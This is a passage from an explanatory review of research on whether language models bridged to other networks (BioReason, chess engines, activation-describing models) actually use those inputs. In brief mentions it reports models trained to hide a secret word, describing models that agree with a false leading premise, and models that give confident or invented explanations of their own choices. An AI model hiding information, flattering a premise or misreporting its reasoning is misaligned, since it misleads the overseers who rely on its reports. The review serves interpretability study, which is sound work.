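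In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) checked part of BioReason's reasoning. Its explanations begin by stating which DNA letter changed into which, and a program can compare this with the DNA itself. On 111 test questions about single substitutions, the version trained with reinforcement learning stated the correct change eight times (7.2%). Random guessing among the 12 possible substitutions would be right about 8% of the time.

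The version with reinforcement learning gave the change as T to C for every test question, including the 34 that didn't involve a simple substitution. The version without reinforcement learning gave a wider range of changes but was correct in only 3.6% of cases. The explanation of PFN1, which starts from a change of C to G, may therefore have been an unusually good example.

Fang and colleagues also scrambled the DNA before it reached Evo2. BioReason's accuracy in naming diseases was 84.7% with both the real and the scrambled DNA. When they combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, the answer matched the text 97.9% of the time.

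The soft tokens may still have carried useful information that BioReason did not use. Fang and colleagues selected 165 questions where the text left more than one disease possible. A linear probe on the bridge's output answered 73.5% of them correctly, compared with 70.8% for a method that used only the text. This is modest evidence, because the difference is four or five questions and most of it came from one gene.

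These tests used versions of BioReason from a later study because, according to Fang and colleagues, the original team had not released its own. The original may have relied more on the DNA. The tests also covered only the disease task, so they don't contradict the evidence that Evo2 helps to identify harmful mutations. ChatNT, another system that connects a DNA network to a language model, did rely on the DNA for one task. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 50% when Fang and colleagues scrambled the DNA, and its prompts contained no text from which it could have guessed the answer.

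### Training on the changed letter

QUEEN's bridge learned from direct questions about the board. Fang and colleagues tried something similar with BioReason, replacing the long explanations in its training data with a short statement of the original and changed DNA letters, followed by the disease.

With short stretches of DNA, BioReason then stated the change correctly in 67% of test cases, but in only 12% when the DNA was scrambled, so it was now clearly using the soft tokens. However, 135 of the 145 test questions involved DNA that had also appeared in training. On DNA that was not in the training data, its accuracy was 15%, barely above the 11% it would have reached by always giving the most common answer.

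BioReason had apparently learned to recognize familiar sequences and recall what had changed in them, rather than comparing the two versions to find the change. Chess positions could allow the same shortcut, but QUEEN's curriculum used far more questions, which makes memorizing the answers much harder. The new training also did little for the main task, since scrambling the DNA lowered disease accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Knowing the changed letter adds little when the gene's name already reveals the answer.

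### Experts and rubrics

BioReason-Pro, a successor, predicts what proteins do. Its language model receives vectors from the protein network ESM3, along with text that includes another program's predictions. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* reports that 27 of the developers' colleagues compared the model's predictions with entries in UniProt, a curated protein database, and preferred the model's version 79% of the time. A separate laboratory at the institute reached similar conclusions for proteins longer than 150 amino acids, but found that the model performed poorly on short ones.

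Expert judgement is a much better check than a single example, but it tests whether a description of a protein is right, not how the system arrived at it. Fang and colleagues again found that explanations and answers didn't always match. They mixed text about two related proteins with different functions, and looked at 53 cases where part of the text pointed to a function that the rest did not support. In 23 of them, the system described that function in its own words in the explanation but left it out of the final answer. One explanation mentioned a part of the protein that recognizes DNA, but the list of functions that followed didn't include DNA binding. Contradictory text probably makes such mismatches more common than they are in normal use.

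Biologists also lack a standard way to grade long explanations, according to *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026). The paper proposes a measure called rubric recall and involves experts in the evaluation. Recall normally means the share of required points that an answer covers. By that measure, a model that began every explanation with a T changing to a C could still score well if the rest was sound, unless the experts included the changed letter among the required points.

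## Whether the language model reads the vectors or guesses

BioReason usually named the right disease, even though it described every DNA change as T to C. A chess system could fail in the same way. If a language model connected to Leela writes that White threatens mate on f7, it may have read this in Leela's activations or worked it out from the position in its prompt. It may also have guessed, because commentators often mention f7 when a queen and a bishop both attack it.

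Most direct tests of this problem used a language model as the source. It processes a text, and a second language model, the describing model, receives its activations and answers questions about them. Both ways of guessing are also possible in chess. For example, a language model connected to Leela can recover the board and look for threats itself, just as a describing model can recover the source's input text from the activations and answer from that. QUEEN's training begins with questions that teach it to recover the board.

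The success rates in these experiments carry over to chess much less well than the controls do, because the describing model is usually a copy of the source model. The copy uses the same coordinates and has mostly learned the same facts, while a chess network shares neither with a language model.

### A benchmark that needs no activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for every token of the text. Patchscopes, which needs no training, inserts the activations for one token into each layer of the describing model in turn, and the result counts as correct if any of these attempts gives the right answer.

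The benchmark covers general knowledge. For example, the source processes a text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the describing model has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues also gave the same language models the text without the activations.

| What the describing model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
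| Only the text | 64% | 68% |

Llama does just as well as LIT without activations, because it can name the currencies itself. LIT's 64% therefore does not show that it reads the source's knowledge.

LIT doesn't receive the text, so to answer from it, LIT would first have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama answered from the reconstruction and got 64% right on average, compared with 61% for LIT on the same layer. This doesn't prove that LIT recovers the text, and LIT did better on the two tasks about athletes. But a good score on this benchmark isn't enough to tell whether LIT reads the answer in the activations or recovers the text and guesses from that.

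### Facts that only the source has learned

Li and colleagues then tested the describing model on facts it couldn't know. They invented 72 people, such as Mohammad Aziz, who comes from Pakistan and likes cricket, and trained the source, but not the describing model, on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. The source then processed the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the describing model had to name his country.

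Pakistan is a good guess from the name Aziz alone, so a second version shuffled the details so that Aziz came from France and liked skiing. A third version used invented names and countries, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The table shows LIT's answers about countries, with Llama as both the source model and the describing model.

| What the source learned | Answers that match what the source learned | Answers that match the original details |
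|---|---|---|
| Original details | 72% | 72% |
| Shuffled details | 3% | 94% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | – |

The second row is strong evidence of guessing. The source had learned that Aziz was from France, but the describing model usually gave the country that fitted the name. It had apparently recovered the name from the activations and relied on its own knowledge for the rest. The describing model's answers matched the original details more often when the source had learned the shuffled ones (94%) than when it had learned the originals (72%). If only the name mattered, these figures should be about equal. Perhaps the name was easier to recover from one source than from the other.

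Li and colleagues also trained the describing model on an invented world, then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on that world. A model that used only the information in the activations would never have given the invented answers. With LIT, the describing model gave them 27% of the time, averaged over six kinds of detail.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Li and colleagues asked LIT a question about the New Zealand coin and added that the official currency "must be" the shekel, and LIT's answer agreed. A chess student who asks "Isn't White threatening mate?" could likewise get a yes when White is not.

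The facts tested in these experiments may not have been in the activations. The source model could complete the sentence "Gravos Brixuna is from" for most of the invented people, but it doesn't need to compute the country when it processes only a name. On a related set of invented people, linear probes averaged 25% accuracy, and guessing would have given at least 10% because each question had at most ten possible answers. Some of the failures therefore probably occurred because the activations lacked the facts, not because the describing model misread them. Even so, the describing model gave confident wrong answers where a reliable one would have indicated that it couldn't tell.

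Li and colleagues recommend testing with facts that only the source has learned, either through extra training or from more recent training data. They also suggest collecting inputs on which the source and the describing model give different answers. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the source's activations, it is probably reading them.

Li and colleagues also tried a describing model from a different family, which is closer to the chess case. Ministral scored between 0% and 20% with LIT on the general-knowledge tasks when given Llama's activations, while Llama scored 41% to 84%. Given activations from a text about paella, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan. Li and colleagues say their training may have been inadequate. LLAMIA and QUEEN trained their bridges on millions of examples, and QUEEN's near-perfect answers about the board show that a bridge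 between very different networks can work.

### Later evidence for reading

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied to an early version of this criticism in *Activation Oracles*. They trained describing models on a more varied set of about a million examples and built their own version of the shuffled test. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. They also doubt that the source's activations firmly encode the facts.

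Karvonen and colleagues' better evidence comes from 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The describing model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the models' internals. The word was not in the text, so recovering the text couldn't have produced it. They acknowledge that their describing models often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty.

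Even when the describing model names the correct secret word, the result needs a control, because a model that says a word often can seem good at detecting it. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding some other word. Likewise, a model that mentions forks in half of all chess positions will be right about many of them by chance.

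Asking the same question several times helps identify the answers that are more likely to be right. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in only a fifth of cases, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time. Controls are still needed, because a describing model that guesses from the name could answer "Pakistan" ten times in a row.

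A description can also contain a lot of real information and still be mostly unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions. Given only the description, another language model could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one description of a text about a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell gave three different wrong names.

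Lek and colleagues also used pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't help answer who lent it. In their own trained systems, the right answer was about 3 to 11 times as probable with the description of the right sentence as with the description of the other one. Chess positions that differ by one piece allow the same comparison.

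An accurate description of activations may still not explain a decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Adding activation descriptions from any of three tools did not improve its predictions over using the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but those from one tool, an autoencoder, stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. For a chess engine, such a description might mention a threat and a queen move without stating that the threat caused the move.

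### A bridge too small to memorize the answers

A bridge with many weights could learn the right descriptions by heart. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, made this almost impossible by using a tiny one. They froze a language model and asked it what a word meant, but put one of the model's own vectors in the word's place. The bridge multiplies the vector v by a single learned number a, then adds a learned vector b:

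```
soft token = a × v + b
```

The number of parameters is the length of the vector plus one, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The training data paired vectors with existing descriptions. Many of the vectors represented features like those Lin and colleagues found in BT4, and a language model had written their labels. To check a new description, Pepper and colleagues had the model write texts that fitted it, then counted how many activated the feature. The table gives the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, counting only the best of each method's six tries per feature.

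| Source of the description | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Trained bridge | 71% |
| Training label and five paraphrases | 63% |
| Training label, repeated | 55% |
| Untrained method | 49% |

One feature's training label described completing a code snippet, but only 2% of the texts based on that label activated the feature. With the trained bridge, the model described code that responds to events, and up to 100% of the texts based on that description activated the feature. The untrained method produced "a small hill or mound of earth", and none of the texts based on that description activated the feature.

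This is good evidence against guessing, because a description has to predict when the feature is active, not just sound plausible. The tested features were not in the training data, and 4,097 numbers are far too few to store tens of thousands of labels. The lead over the training labels is less certain. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with features from the same developer, the bridge and the paraphrased labels nearly tied at 62.8% and 62.2%.

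The vector b alone accounts for about 85% of the reduction in loss on examples not used in training. Because b is the same for every input, any information about a particular feature had to come from v. When Pepper and colleagues gave the bridge a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

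Two further tests leave more room for guessing. In one, the vectors came from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. With a much larger bridge that used a full matrix, the descriptions pointed to the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. The tiny bridge reached 79%. The descriptions therefore depend on the vector, but since the prompt names the topic, the model could get the topic right just by recovering the prompt.

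The other test measured whether the descriptions included a step that the model never writes down. Llama completes the sentence "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. For 91% of 500 such sentences, at least one description from the trained bridge mentioned the missing name, compared with 56% without training. But the describing model is the same Llama, and Pepper and colleagues chose only questions for which it knew the missing name. If the vector conveys only "The Republic", the model can add Plato from its own knowledge, which counts as a success. The test would have been stronger with a describing model that didn't know the author. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that trained bridges can still learn to produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations.

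A bridge this small wouldn't work for Leela, because scaling and shifting can't translate between unrelated coordinates. A larger bridge can memorize more, so checking its descriptions is more important. Pepper and colleagues' check is easy to adapt. If a language model describes one of BT4's features as "the enemy queen threatens mate", a program can collect positions that fit the description and count how often the feature is active. Lin and colleagues found a feature that is active in only 10% of such positions, so this would be a poor description of it.

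### Skills without explanations

A language model may also be unable to explain something it has learned to do. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes an experiment without a bridge. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer four kinds of question without writing out any reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers.

The easiest task was sorting a list of numbers. In another task, the model looked up two symbols in a table to get two numbers, subtracted the smaller from the larger, and looked up the result in a second table to get a colour. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction. The other two tasks were chess puzzles and an invented game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture only from certain squares.

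The models got better at all four tasks, but they did not get better at explaining the chess moves or the invented game, and made up false reasons and rules. They could usually explain the sorting, although they sometimes claimed the order was alphabetical. Even the correct explanations may have been guesses, since increasing order is the most obvious rule. In a version of the table task that used addition, the models often named the right rule, but they had done so about as often before any training.

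The evidence is weaker for chess because the long training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about the game. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to answer questions about chess with only moves. The models may still have access to their own reasons but no longer be able to put them into words. Both models are also small by current standards.

QUEEN shows a similar combination of strong moves and poor explanations. When such a model gives a false reason, it may still have used the vectors to choose the move, but not to explain it. To find out whether the vectors influence an explanation, researchers would have to change them and see whether the explanation changes.

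### A test for a threat

The existing controls for chess don't test individual concepts. Harini and colleagues shuffled soft tokens and tried a raw board encoder, but measured only overall scores. Bhaskar and colleagues checked for copying by comparing moves. A test for one concept, such as a threat, could use the version of LLAMIA that receives soft tokens but no engine text.

In the earlier position, Black is to move. White's queen on f3 threatens checkmate by taking the pawn on f7, where the bishop on c4 would protect it. The prompt describes this position and asks whether White threatens mate. The researchers keep the prompt the same and change only the activations that the bridge receives.

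First, they replace the activations with those from a twin position in which White's bishop is on e2. The queen would have no protection on f7, so Black's king could take it.

In a second trial, they use the activations from the original position but remove BT4's representation of the mate threat, for example with Lin and colleagues' method of finding features and switching them off. The activations still represent the bishop on c4.

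| What the language model relies on | Answer with the original activations | Answer with the twin's activations | Answer with only the threat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and its own knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The board, recovered from the activations | Yes | No | Yes |
| BT4's representation of the threat | Yes | No | No |

Using only the twin's activations wouldn't be enough, because a "no" could mean that the language model found the bishop on e2 and worked out the rest itself. A "no" in the last column would be wrong for the board in the prompt, so it would be good evidence that the model relied on BT4's representation rather than working out the answer itself.

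A "yes" in the last column is harder to interpret. BT4 often encodes the same information in several features, so the researchers should use a probe to check that the soft tokens no longer encode the threat but still encode the bishop on c4. They should also remove an unrelated feature of similar strength, in case any damage to the activations changes the answer.

The test needs many positions, including some without a threat. In those, the researchers can add the threat feature and see whether the language model reports a mate that isn't there. They should also record the probability of "yes" as well as the answer. On one yes/no task, Bauer and colleagues found that a describing model said "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But when they compared cases where the right answer was "yes" with cases where it was "no", the model gave "yes" a higher probability in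 the "yes" case in 83% of comparisons.

The test would need to be slightly different for QUEEN. QUEEN's prompt contains no board, so the first row of the table would apply only if its language model gave the same answer for every position. The language model also receives activations from every layer of BT5, so the researchers would have to remove the threat from all of them.

A language model may combine several sources of information. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 given the original activations, 0.5 with the threat removed, and still 0.9 with the unrelated feature removed. It would then be relying partly on the chess network's representation of the threat and partly on something else, which the result with the twin's activations would help identify.
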